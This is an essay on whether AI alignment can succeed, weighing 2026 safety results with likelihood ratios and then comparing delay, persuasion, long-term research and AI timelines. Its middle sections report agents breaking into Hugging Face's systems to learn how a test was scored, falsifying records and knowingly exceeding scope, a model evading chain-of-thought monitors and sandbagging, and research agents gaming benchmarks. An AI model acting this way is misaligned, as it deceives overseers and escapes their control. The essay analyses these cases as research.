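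The study's most relevant evidence on strong misalignment comes from an early test in which a weaker model helped align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one brought the unfinished model to 65% on an alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. However, the weaker and stronger models were only two points apart on a capability index (156 and 158), and the unfinished model had already received some training relevant to alignment.

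If cheap agents can do useful alignment research, more of it can happen in the time available, which makes strong misalignment somewhat less likely. But pessimists can accept that a small model can learn to flatter people less, because they worry about failures that nobody knows how to measure. These agents needed a benchmark for everything they fixed. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would last through a lot of further training on other tasks.

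Suppose a result like this had a 50% chance of appearing by 2026 if strong misalignment is false, and a 40% chance if it is true. The likelihood ratio is then 1.25.

### A low risk rating that used to be lower

Developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what they found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that the model got the best scores of any model to date on the company's behavioural audit, which puts it through thousands of simulated scenarios.

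Anthropic rates its models as low-risk in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. A model can be low-risk because it is aligned, because it is too weak to do much damage, or because people would stop it in time, and the report uses all three arguments. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from the milder kinds. In a strong-misalignment world, models still too weak to cause a catastrophe could get the same low rating. Their risk rating would rise only once they became more capable, which might be too late.

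Anthropic gives four lines of evidence for the claim about unnoticed misalignment. It judges that each makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". The combined judgment is reasonable as long as the four are not all wrong for the same reason. But if models can tell when they are being tested, both the assessment of the new models and the experience with earlier ones could be misleading. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its argument, along with the possibility that models' capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

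Anthropic's rating of the risk from its own models has also got worse. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's summer 2025 models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic still called the risk very low, but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. By August 2026 it had raised the rating to "low". Zvi Mowshowitz's explanation, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, is that "Alignment techniques are improving, but capabilities are improving faster". For example, a model that misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but does ten times as much damage each time is five times as dangerous, even though its test scores are better.

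In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside review of Anthropic's argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call it relatively lightweight and say they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it redacted nothing. A review like this can find mistakes in Anthropic's reasoning, but it adds little independent evidence about how the models behave. A critic of the Opus 4.8 system card raises the related worry that Anthropic relied on AI graders very similar to the model they were grading.

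### A better-behaved model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI reported mixed safety results for GPT-6 Astra when it released the model in September 2026. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope of its task. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

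Some results on monitoring are discouraging. Models like Astra write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and automated monitors check it for signs of trouble. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught and sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. Staged tests like these are better evidence of what a model can do than of what it usually does. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text.

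Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes models that may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. The second trend makes the first harder to confirm. If monitors catch 80 of an old model's 100 misbehaviours but only 40 of a new model's 100, the number of flags halves although the new model behaves no better. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

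Some of the loss may come from choices that companies could reverse. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used a looped transformer design in Astra, and that several safety experts were alarmed. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could not read models' reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, warned that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might, and he urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. If companies could agree on one, they would preserve readable reasoning, which alignment researchers rely on.

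Astra and Opus 5.5 both did better on alignment tests than the models they replaced. Companies train models to do well on such tests, so this result was likely whether or not strong misalignment is true. Its estimated probability is 88% if strong misalignment is false and 80% if it is true, a ratio of 1.1, which is slight evidence against strong misalignment. The decline in monitoring is slight evidence for it, because it weakens one of the main ways to notice misalignment. The corresponding estimates are 54% and 60%, a ratio of 0.9. OpenAI had little to gain from publishing this second finding, so it deserves more trust than a good score from the same company.

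### Agents that knew they were out of scope

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited outside investigators to study the agents' behavior. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. Because there was so much material, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable.

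OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to take part in the intrusion. A flaw in the test had given many agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for ways to get a passing score anyway. The investigators think the agents intruded mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and some tried to falsify records of their actions.

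The agents joined in even though they recognised that the intrusion was outside the scope of their tasks. Großmann quotes one agent's reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The agents understood the limits that people had set but put the score first, so misunderstanding can't explain what they did. Barnett and Gillen expect this kind of behaviour by default.

The 700 were not a typical sample of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, because those that found the others often had impossible tasks. But the vast majority of the agents in contact on the afternoon of the intrusion took part. Rare behaviour that spreads among agents is a serious problem for a company that plans to run huge numbers of them.

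One of the investigators wrote, in a personal capacity, that compared with the cheating known about six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The investigator expected that within another six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Some readers were less sure how to interpret the incident. One suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to finish their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do that. This less dramatic explanation isn't very reassuring, because it could also be true of a much more capable system that caused a catastrophe.

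The incident is strong evidence that alignment had not succeeded by July 2026, but much weaker evidence that it can't succeed, since OpenAI's methods then were only a small part of what researchers could try. Less than two months later, OpenAI reported that the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, was better at staying within scope, which suggests that training can reduce this kind of failure. Suppose an incident like this had a 40% chance of happening by now if strong misalignment is false and a 50% chance if it is true; the likelihood ratio is then 0.8.

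### Do the results carry over to more capable systems?

All these ratios are close to 1 because the results concern current systems, and there are several reasons to doubt that they apply to systems that could cause a catastrophe.

A more capable model may be better at recognising tests. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who trained models on texts describing how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that knowing about tests can make a model look safer than it is. Großmann also cites research, including work by Baker and colleagues (2025), showing that a model trained against a monitor that reads its reasoning can learn to conceal its misbehaviour.

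A trend can also reverse. Gao and colleagues (2023), whom Großmann also cites, trained models to score highly on an imperfect measure of quality. With more training, the true quality first rose and then fell. Someone who saw only the first part of that curve would have predicted that more training would keep helping. Alignment methods that work well today could be on the rising part of such a curve.

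The main reply is that if each generation of models is only slightly more capable than the last, the results need to carry over only from one generation to the next, not straight from today's models to a superintelligence. Developers can find out what went wrong in one generation and fix it in the next, as OpenAI seems to have done to some extent with Astra. They can also use each aligned generation to help align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 is a small example.

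This would make success more likely, but a chain of small steps can still fail. Suppose it takes ten generations to reach a superintelligence, and developers have a 95% chance of aligning each one if they aligned the one before. Their chance of aligning all ten is then about 60%, compared with about 90% if the chance for each generation were 99%. In this illustrative example, a small improvement in reliability at each step makes overall success much more likely, so research could matter a lot if progress is gradual.

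In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) question the part of the reply that relies on AI help. They concentrate on the danger that the research looks convincing but contains serious errors that nobody notices. They set aside the dangers that AI systems doing the research might sabotage it, or that these systems and their human colleagues might fail to find a solution and know it. They argue that alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks whose results are hard to check, and that people and AI systems could make the same systematic mistakes on them. Developers would then be wrongly confident that they had aligned the next generation of AI systems.

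Chen and colleagues largely accept this. They chose failures with public benchmarks partly so that fixes could be tested without relying on somebody's judgement. Both papers therefore agree that AI systems are most useful where people can measure success, but they leave open how much of alignment can be measured. If most of it can, more computing power can do much of the remaining work. But deciding what to measure may be the hardest part, and the agents have not yet shown that they can help with it.

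Even with good benchmarks, Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of those attempts became a reported result. The team warns that these agents did not try hard to avoid detection, and that an AI researcher more intent on high scores could manipulate the evaluation.

Progress may also slow as the problems get harder. Because each training run took half an hour, five agents could test about 150 methods in two days. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked for three days, the same five agents would need three months to test as many. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment might therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. AI help was also still limited in September 2026. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace its research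 scientists and engineers, and that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of development for any sustained period.

Gradual progress is a good reason to expect some of today's results to carry over to more capable systems, particularly for failures that are easy to see, as the intrusion at Hugging Face was once people looked. But if a misaligned system behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave successfully, developers will have no earlier failures to correct.

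### Updating on the results together

Suppose a person put the probability of strong misalignment at 30% before seeing any of these results, which is odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. To update, she divides the odds by the ratio for each result. The table gives the ratios from this section, along with those of two people who read the same results differently, one more hopefully and the other more pessimistically.

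| Result | Ratios above | Hopeful reader | Pessimistic reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents reduce ten measurable failures | 1.25 | 2 | 1.1 |
| New models do better on alignment tests | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| Agents join an intrusion they know is out of scope | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Reasoning becomes harder to monitor | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| All four multiplied together | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.40 |
| Probability of strong misalignment, starting from 30% | 30% | 16% | 51% |

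With the ratios from this section, the good and bad results cancel out almost exactly, so her belief should stay about the same. The other two readers end up far apart, although both figures are probably too extreme. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the results are independent once we know whether strong misalignment is true. But greater model capability could explain both the intrusion and the decline in monitoring, so the pessimistic reader may be counting some evidence twice.

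Her starting point matters at least as much as the evidence. If she had started at 80%, she would have ended at 64% with the hopeful ratios and 91% with the pessimistic ones. Anyone who began with a firm opinion can still hold it after seeing these four results.

So the results have not shown whether strong misalignment is likely. Under a solvability-first rule with a threshold of 10%, even the hopeful reader would still be waiting. Under the break-even rule, all three readers who started at 30% should choose alignment if g is ten times a. If g is only twice a, the pessimistic reader should narrowly prefer the alternative.

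The researchers closest to these results also disagree, but more about how great the danger is than about whether alignment can work. Chen and colleagues think that automating this kind of alignment training could become practical in the near term. Mowshowitz expects the risk to keep rising and warns against treating the lack of a disaster so far as evidence that it is falling, but he also says that alignment techniques are improving. Kokotajlo is asking companies to preserve a safety tool, which suggests he thinks some measures could help.

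A result could settle the matter only if it were much more likely in one kind of world than in the other. For example, one team could secretly train dangerous goals into a series of increasingly capable models, and another team could try to find and remove those goals with help only from weaker models. The chance that the second team would keep succeeding as the capability gap grew might be 60% if strong misalignment is false and 15% if it is true. With that ratio of 4, continued success would be enough on its own to lower s from 30% to just under 10%.

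## What to do if alignment research cannot succeed

Even if strong misalignment were certain, only alignment research would be futile. A person could still affect whether anybody builds the dangerous AI, when they build it, and how well people live until then. The solvability-first rule is based on the mistaken assumption that someone who cannot do useful alignment research should do something unrelated to AI, such as treating malaria.

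Some people conclude nearly the opposite, that she should ignore strong-misalignment worlds and carry on with alignment research as if the problem were solvable.

### Playing to your outs

People often call this "playing to your outs". Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, took the phrase from Magic: The Gathering, a card game in which each player draws from a shuffled deck. If a player will lose next turn unless she draws one particular card, she should play so that drawing it wins her the game, even if she loses more heavily when it doesn't come, because a heavy defeat is no worse for her than a narrow one.

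As an argument about alignment, it goes:

1. If strong misalignment is true, the catastrophe will happen whatever she does.
2. So in a strong-misalignment world, all her options are equally good.
3. A world where all her options are equally good cannot affect which of them is best.
4. So she should choose as if strong misalignment were false.

The third premise is right. If two jobs pay the same on rainy days, she can choose between them by comparing only their pay on sunny days, however often it rains. The first premise is wrong, because work other than alignment research might stop people from building the AI. Even if the catastrophe is certain, some of her options are better than others because they help people in the meantime.

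Ignoring the worlds where strong misalignment is true can lead a researcher to choose much less useful work. In the earlier example, a year spent persuading governments to delay dangerous AI did 9 units of good if strong misalignment was true and 1 if it was false, while a year of alignment research did 0 and 10. If she puts strong misalignment at 80%, the expected good is 7.4 units for persuading governments and 2 for alignment research. If she considers only the worlds where strong misalignment is false, she compares 1 with 10 and chooses alignment research.

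People now use Ladish's phrase "playing to your outs" for this argument, but he did not make it. He told readers not to assume that some unlikely scheme would work, and said that playing to their outs might mean spending most of their time looking for them. The possible outs he named included ways of slowing AI, as well as new alignment strategies and talented recruits.

Several readers of his post still thought the card game was a bad model. A player can work out which cards would save her, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive, so a person who plays to the one she can see may ruin the rest without noticing. A player also loses nothing by trying a desperate move, whereas a drastic measure in real life can cause a lot of suffering. Improving humanity's chances by 2 percentage points might justify that suffering, but improving them by 0.02 points might not. A hundred people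 who each play to a different out could also easily get in each other's way.

### Stacking assumptions

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued against assuming whatever one needs to be true. In a post on 1 April 2022, he wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and suggested that people aim to help it "die with dignity", by which he meant continuing to improve humanity's chances while being honest about how bad they were. The post's title was partly an April Fools' joke, but the argument was serious. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" but in 80 seconds* explains that people who change their beliefs to stay motivated start making bad predictions about AI and then bad decisions.

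His main warning was that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Suppose a researcher has a plan that will work if three things are true: today's alignment methods also work on a superintelligence, the company that builds it has a two-year lead, and the company spends those two years on safety. She gives each a 30% chance, independently of the others. Whenever she doubts one, she tells herself humanity is doomed if it is false, so she may as well assume it is true. By the third assumption, she is planning for a world with a probability of only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

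A colleague suggests a duller plan that needs only the first assumption and, if that holds, has a 20% chance of working. Its overall chance of success is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%, more than twice that of the researcher's plan. But she rejects it because, in the world she has imagined, her own plan is certain to work and her colleague's has only a 20% chance.

She could have safely made the first assumption, since both plans depend on it and the chance that it is false reduces their odds in the same proportion. Ladish makes a similar distinction between "comfortable improbabilities" and things that have to go right for humanity to survive. He thinks it is reasonable to work on one necessary part of a plan even if the other parts will probably fail. This is right as long as the part is necessary, but people easily mistake what their favourite plan requires for what every plan requires.

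Yudkowsky also thought that desperate schemes usually do harm. Suppose other people's efforts have a 4% chance of saving humanity, and the researcher's plan would destroy those efforts, perhaps by discrediting everyone who worries about AI. If she goes ahead, humanity's chance falls from 4% to 2.7%. She would not notice this if she assumed humanity was doomed without her plan.

People may also be bad at judging how likely their plans are to work. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* describes an exercise in which people had to plan the solution to a puzzle before trying it. One participant gave each of three attempts about a 50% chance, and all three failed for reasons that surprised them. This is weak evidence, because someone with accurate estimates would still fail all three one time in eight. Another participant's first plan worked. But the puzzle was small and had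 a known solution, and planning for superintelligence is presumably much harder.

Yudkowsky's alternative can favour the option with the lower chance of survival. He measured dignity in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. On this scale, raising humanity's chance from 0.01% to 0.02% counts for about as much as raising it from 1% to 2%, although the second saves a hundred times as many lives in expectation. One reader compared a guaranteed 0.5% chance of survival with a 50/50 gamble between 0.1% and 1%. The gamble is better because it gives humanity a 0.55% chance overall, but it scores lower because its average log odds are those of a 0.32% chance. Yudkowsky replied that log odds were a way for people to motivate themselves in the short term, and that in the long term they should maximise the actual probability.

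He advised preparing for good surprises without betting on a particular one. In a discussion a few months earlier, he had said he wanted a trustworthy team that could run large machine-learning projects in secret, because humanity would probably need one in any world where an unexpected discovery made alignment possible. A colleague later clarified, with his approval, that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk from AI.

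### Weighing the hard case against the easy one

Someone who thinks alignment is probably very hard could still work on it as though it were easy, if that is where she can do the most good. The alignment researcher Tamsin Leake rejects this reasoning in a post urging people to keep working on hard alignment. Leake multiplies the probability of each case by the value people could get in it, and compares the results. "Hard" means roughly that MIRI is right about the problem, and "easy" means that some of MIRI's assumptions are wrong and the world is easier to save.

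Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that alignment is hard. A project for the hard case would raise humanity's chance of survival by 1 in 10,000 if alignment is hard, and a project for the easy case would raise it by 3 in 10,000 if alignment is easy. The expected increase is 0.8 in 10,000 for the first project and 0.6 in 10,000 for the second, so she should work on the hard case even though that project would have a smaller effect in the case it is meant for. If the hard-case project were half as effective, the easy-case project would be better.

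Leake's argument therefore requires that someone have a workable plan for the hard case, and Leake says their own plan is workable enough. Most people in the field are less confident in any such plan. The argument also doesn't help in a strong-misalignment world. It is a good reply to people who want to ignore hard problems, but not to people who think the problem can't be solved in time.

Leake adds that the difficulty of alignment is a logical fact, so it is the same in every possible future, just as a large number that is prime in one future is prime in every other. Some people hope to save at least the futures where alignment is easy, but if alignment is hard, no such futures exist. This doesn't change the expected value of either project, since the researcher still doesn't know whether alignment is easy or hard. But if it is hard, a project that depends on easy alignment saves nobody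 in any future.

### Slowing or stopping AI

If strong misalignment is true, the most direct way to prevent the catastrophe is to stop people from building the AI. *What would we do if alignment were futile?* lists several ways to slow development, though its author no longer endorses the essay. People could persuade the leading companies and researchers not to deploy misaligned AI, turn public opinion against the research, or get the United States to extend its export controls. Those controls can cover source code and technical data as well as computer chips, so they could also make research harder to publish. The essay's last resort is to treat dangerous AI research like the spread of nuclear weapons, with measures from sanctions to war.

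Even a short delay is valuable when everyone's life is at stake. With eight billion people alive, delaying the catastrophe by one year would add eight billion years of life in total. A campaigner with a one-in-a-million chance of causing that delay would add 8,000 years of life in expectation, as much as saving about 530 children who would each live for another fifteen years.

A long delay could make the strong misalignment hypothesis false, because the hypothesis depends on how much time researchers have. Suppose alignment needs thirty years of research and dangerous AI is ten years away. A five-year delay would only postpone the catastrophe, but a twenty-year delay would give researchers enough time. If alignment is impossible however long people work on it, preventing the catastrophe would require a permanent ban on dangerous AI.

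Halting AGI development only works if everyone stops. Yudkowsky pointed out that if two careful companies give up, a third can build the same AI a year or so later. Readers of the futility essay added that a shortage of chips might push researchers to find more efficient methods, and that strict controls might convince rival countries that AGI is within reach. One reader doubted that governments would cooperate even if powerful aliens threatened to punish them for building AGI.

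Sceptics also point to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The US government paused funding for some of this work for three years but never banned the research outright. If governments cannot agree to ban it, the sceptics say, they are unlikely to agree on a ban for AI, which is worth far more money. Optimists reply that governments did create an international agency to inspect nuclear facilities, and that few companies can afford the most advanced AI research, so inspectors would have few places to check. AI companies are easier to find than small virology laboratories, but they have far more money to spend on resisting a ban.

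Delay also has drawbacks. If aligned AI is possible, people may die of diseases that it would have cured. A policy that made life much worse for everyone might be worth it if it saved the whole future, but probably not if it only gave us three more years. The case for delay is therefore strongest when the measures are tolerable and might last long enough for something else to change.

These difficulties did not deter Yudkowsky. He said in a 2023 interview that he had expected very little support for a halt to large AI training runs, until friends told him that people outside the technology industry were often open to the idea. He thought it would be foolish not to try for one. MIRI shifted towards policy in January 2024.

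### Convincing other people

Few people will accept a costly delay because a few researchers are pessimistic. MIRI describes its communications work mainly as a way to support its policy work and bring its concerns into mainstream discussion. An impossibility proof would be the most dramatic evidence, but clear explanations and experiments that outsiders can repeat would also help.

The essay on futility assumes that people will act on good evidence. A reader objected that governments seldom restrict a technology because of a careful argument, and usually wait until it has done visible harm. The reader thought governments would act only after an event on the scale of the September 11 attacks, and even suggested steering AI research towards systems that could cause a disaster people would survive. This would be reckless, because nobody can be sure in advance that people would survive.

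A safer suggestion was to convince governments by pointing to harm that AI had already done. For example, Facebook's news feed chose posts that would attract clicks, and many people thought this had damaged society. Others feared that this example would bury the technical question in arguments about greed and big business. They also said that Facebook's engineers would see the problem as an ordinary fault that they could fix, and therefore as evidence that alignment was easy. Anyone who uses such examples has to explain why fixing today's failures doesn't show that people could fix the failures of a superintelligence.

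Timing is a further problem. Persuasion is worth most while governments can still act on it, which is usually when the evidence is weaker.

### Work that pays off only if AI is late

Some pessimists conclude that alignment researchers should plan for the long term. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* argues that if no approach can reduce the risk soon, researchers should work on foundations, recruit people and build the field. They would probably not finish before the catastrophe, but if nothing can reduce the risk soon, their other projects would achieve nothing either. The author does not believe that premise, and a reader replied that nobody could be confident of it when people had tried so little.

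The argument shows at most that long-term alignment research is better than short-term alignment research, not that it is better than campaigning for a delay or treating malaria, which the post does not cover. In the example where alignment needs thirty years and AI is ten years away, starting on the foundations achieves nothing by itself. But if researchers found a way to shorten the work from thirty years to twenty-five, campaigners would need to delay AI by fifteen years instead of twenty. Long-term research and delay can therefore each make the other more useful.

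The most ambitious proposals aim to produce better researchers. *New cause area* recommends human intelligence amplification, which means making people much more intelligent, in the hope that they could solve problems that nobody can solve today. One method is reprogenetics, in which parents would use genetic technology to influence their children's genes. A critic who commented on *New cause area* pointed out that a child born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. If AGI arrives within 15 years, it will come before that child can contribute.

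According to the proposal, a pause is the top priority if AGI is close, but people will still need a long-term way out of the danger, and finding one in forty years instead of fifty would be a substantial gain. The size of the gain depends on how reliable the pause is. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that somebody builds dangerous AI despite the pause. Humanity then has about a 45% chance of lasting forty years and a 36% chance of lasting fifty, so the earlier solution adds about 8 percentage points to the chance of survival. If the yearly chance were 20%, humanity would almost certainly not last forty years, and the earlier solution would add about a hundredth of a percentage point.

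A *FAQ* on reprogenetics from August 2026 gives further reasons to start now, including that visible progress on human intelligence might weaken the motivation to create AGI. This is speculative, since companies build AI largely to make money and are unlikely to want to wait decades for cleverer people. Reprogenetics is also ethically controversial, so a campaign for it might turn people against AI safety. Yudkowsky doubted in 2022 that there was enough time for human augmentation but favoured starting anyway. Starting now makes sense for a few people with the right skills, as long as most of the effort to deal with an early catastrophe goes elsewhere.

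The more general case for such projects is that AGI might arrive late. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* argues that people should prepare for AGI in twenty or fifty years as well as in ten. This is especially relevant to someone who thinks alignment is hopeless because time is short, since alignment may not be hopeless if there is more time than she thinks.

### Benefits that arrive first

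A person can also give up on preventing the catastrophe and do good before it happens. Health and animal projects both allow this, so the solvability-first rule is right here that someone could move to unrelated work if alignment research is futile. But the timing of the benefits matters. Suppose one project starts now and helps 1,000 people a year, while another takes twelve years to set up and then helps 3,000 a year. If the catastrophe comes in fifteen years, the first helps 15,000 people and the second 9,000. Over sixty years without a catastrophe, the first would help 60,000 and the second 144,000.

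Some projects lose their value even before any catastrophe. *The future will be weirder than that* criticises a list of projects that includes workshops to teach people how to use AI, because such projects "have an expiration date". AI gets easier to use as it improves, so the workshops become unnecessary. The objection is much weaker for malaria treatment, since a child who recovers benefits for as long as she lives. The main limitation of most early-benefit projects is scale. One person can help many people in fifteen years, but any real chance she had of delaying the catastrophe may have been worth more.

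### Is it reasonable to call alignment hopeless?

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, thought nobody could reasonably believe that technical progress on alignment is hopeless, because people have so often underestimated how fast scientific knowledge would grow and what problems it would solve. He pointed out that eminent people had been wrong about flight, nuclear energy and feeding the world, in some cases only a few years before the breakthrough.

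His examples are a good reason not to trust anyone who is 99% sure that alignment will fail. They are weaker evidence that it will succeed, because people are more likely to remember seemingly impossible things that somebody later did than ones that nobody has done yet. In a similar exchange under the essay on futility, one reader recalled that ten years earlier he would have given SpaceX's Starship rocket about a 2% chance of existing. Another replied that everyone already knew such a rocket could work in theory, and that alignment might be more like a famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

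A critic of Ngo objected that alignment research is in a race with research that makes AI more capable, so if knowledge grows faster than people expect, dangerous AI may arrive sooner too. If alignment was expected to finish second, it still would if both kinds of research took half as long. Ngo replied that nobody knows which of the two problems is easier, and that the line between them is often blurry. If he is right, it is unclear whether fast progress would help or hurt, but the chance of it is still a reason not to be certain of failure.

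Informed people can also change their minds quickly. According to Transformer, David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Either estimate could be wrong, and a person who had given up her career because of either one would have had reason to regret it.

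Ngo's argument does not show that everyone should do alignment research. Suppose it leads the researcher in the earlier example to lower her probability of strong misalignment from 80% to 60%. A year of alignment research is then worth 4 units instead of 2, but a year of work on delay is still worth 5.8. Ngo thought that campaigning for strong government measures could be valuable, though he worried that a movement built around it might become hostile to useful research.

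## How AI timelines change the value of a year of work

The choice between alignment research and trying to delay AI depends partly on how soon powerful AI arrives. If it arrives in two years, most of a ten-year career comes too late to affect it. If it arrives in thirty years, an early mistake about what to work on may hardly matter.

### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project publishes some of the most detailed forecasts. It defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A later milestone is top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

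The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median dates for an automated coder, the dates by which each thought it 50% likely to exist. In August the project reported slightly earlier forecasts, and a third member, Brendan Halstead, published his own. Kokotajlo's *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026) gives a date for AI that does the whole process of AI research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts a similar milestone. For AGI, a reader of the August update reported the Metaculus median but did not say how the question defined AGI.

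| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | 50% by mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | 50% by mid-2030 |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Kokotajlo | September 2026 | AI does all AI research | About 50% by the end of 2028 |
| METR | February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development automated | About 2032 |
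| Metaculus | September 2026 | AGI | 50% by February 2033 |

Others expect a much later date. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has given a median of 2045 for AI that can do all remote work. The survey by Grace and colleagues has a median of 2047, but it dates from 2023, before most of the progress behind the recent forecasts.

The AI Futures Project also assumes in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. Someone planning a career has to allow for laws and pauses herself, so her dates should be somewhat later than the group's.

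One of the group's methods extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster an AI company's programmers work because they have AI. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so the method tracks the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimates that the uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If the doubling time were ten months, the date would be early 2030. The date would also move to 2030 if the present uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure.

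An earlier version of the group's model was more sensitive to its assumptions. METR notes that changing one parameter, which governs whether AI's progress on long tasks keeps accelerating, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since added two methods, one based on uplift and one on AI companies' revenue, and all three give similar dates, which is mildly reassuring. But the same few people chose the parameters for every method, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

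### Why one date is a poor basis for a plan

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should plan around a distribution of dates instead of a single estimate, and the blog Multiplier applies his point to career decisions.

A single date leaves out much of Kokotajlo's own forecast. Earlier in 2026 he thought the most likely year for top-expert-dominating AI was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. He gave a 28% chance that it would arrive in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would be preparing for an outcome he gave about a one-in-three chance.

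Suppose a researcher can choose between a quick project worth 1 unit and a slow one worth 3 units, which takes five years and achieves nothing if powerful AI arrives first. Her median date for powerful AI is four years away, but she thinks there is a 45% chance that it will take more than five. The slow project is therefore worth 1.35 units in expectation, and she should choose it. If she treated her median date as a deadline, she would value the slow project at zero and choose the quick one.

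A late median can mislead her in the other direction. If her median is fifteen years away, she may forget that she also sees a 10% chance of AI arriving within three years. How much that 10% should affect her plans depends on what she could achieve in those three years.

### Why early arrival may deserve extra weight

Leverage is how much a unit of work is expected to achieve if AI arrives at a given date, regardless of how likely that date is. The weight of a scenario is its probability multiplied by its leverage. If one scenario is half as likely as another but the same work would achieve four times as much in it, it should get twice the weight.

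Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, all else being equal, work has more leverage in scenarios where AI arrives early. If AI arrives in three years, almost all the work on the problem will have come from people who can already do it, whereas by 2050 people who are now children will have had time to contribute. If returns are logarithmic, an extra year of work is worth more in the early scenario because less work will have been done in total.

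In the earlier example, alignment could need anything from 10,000 to 100 million researcher-years. Suppose the total work done will reach 20,000 researcher-years if AI arrives early and 200,000 if it arrives late, and that late arrival is four times as likely. All these figures are illustrative.

| | Early arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 80% |
| Researcher-years done by then | 20,000 | 200,000 |
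| Chance that one extra year makes the difference | 1 in 184,000 | 1 in 1.84 million |
| Share of the total weight | 71% | 29% |

Most of the value of her year comes from the less likely scenario.

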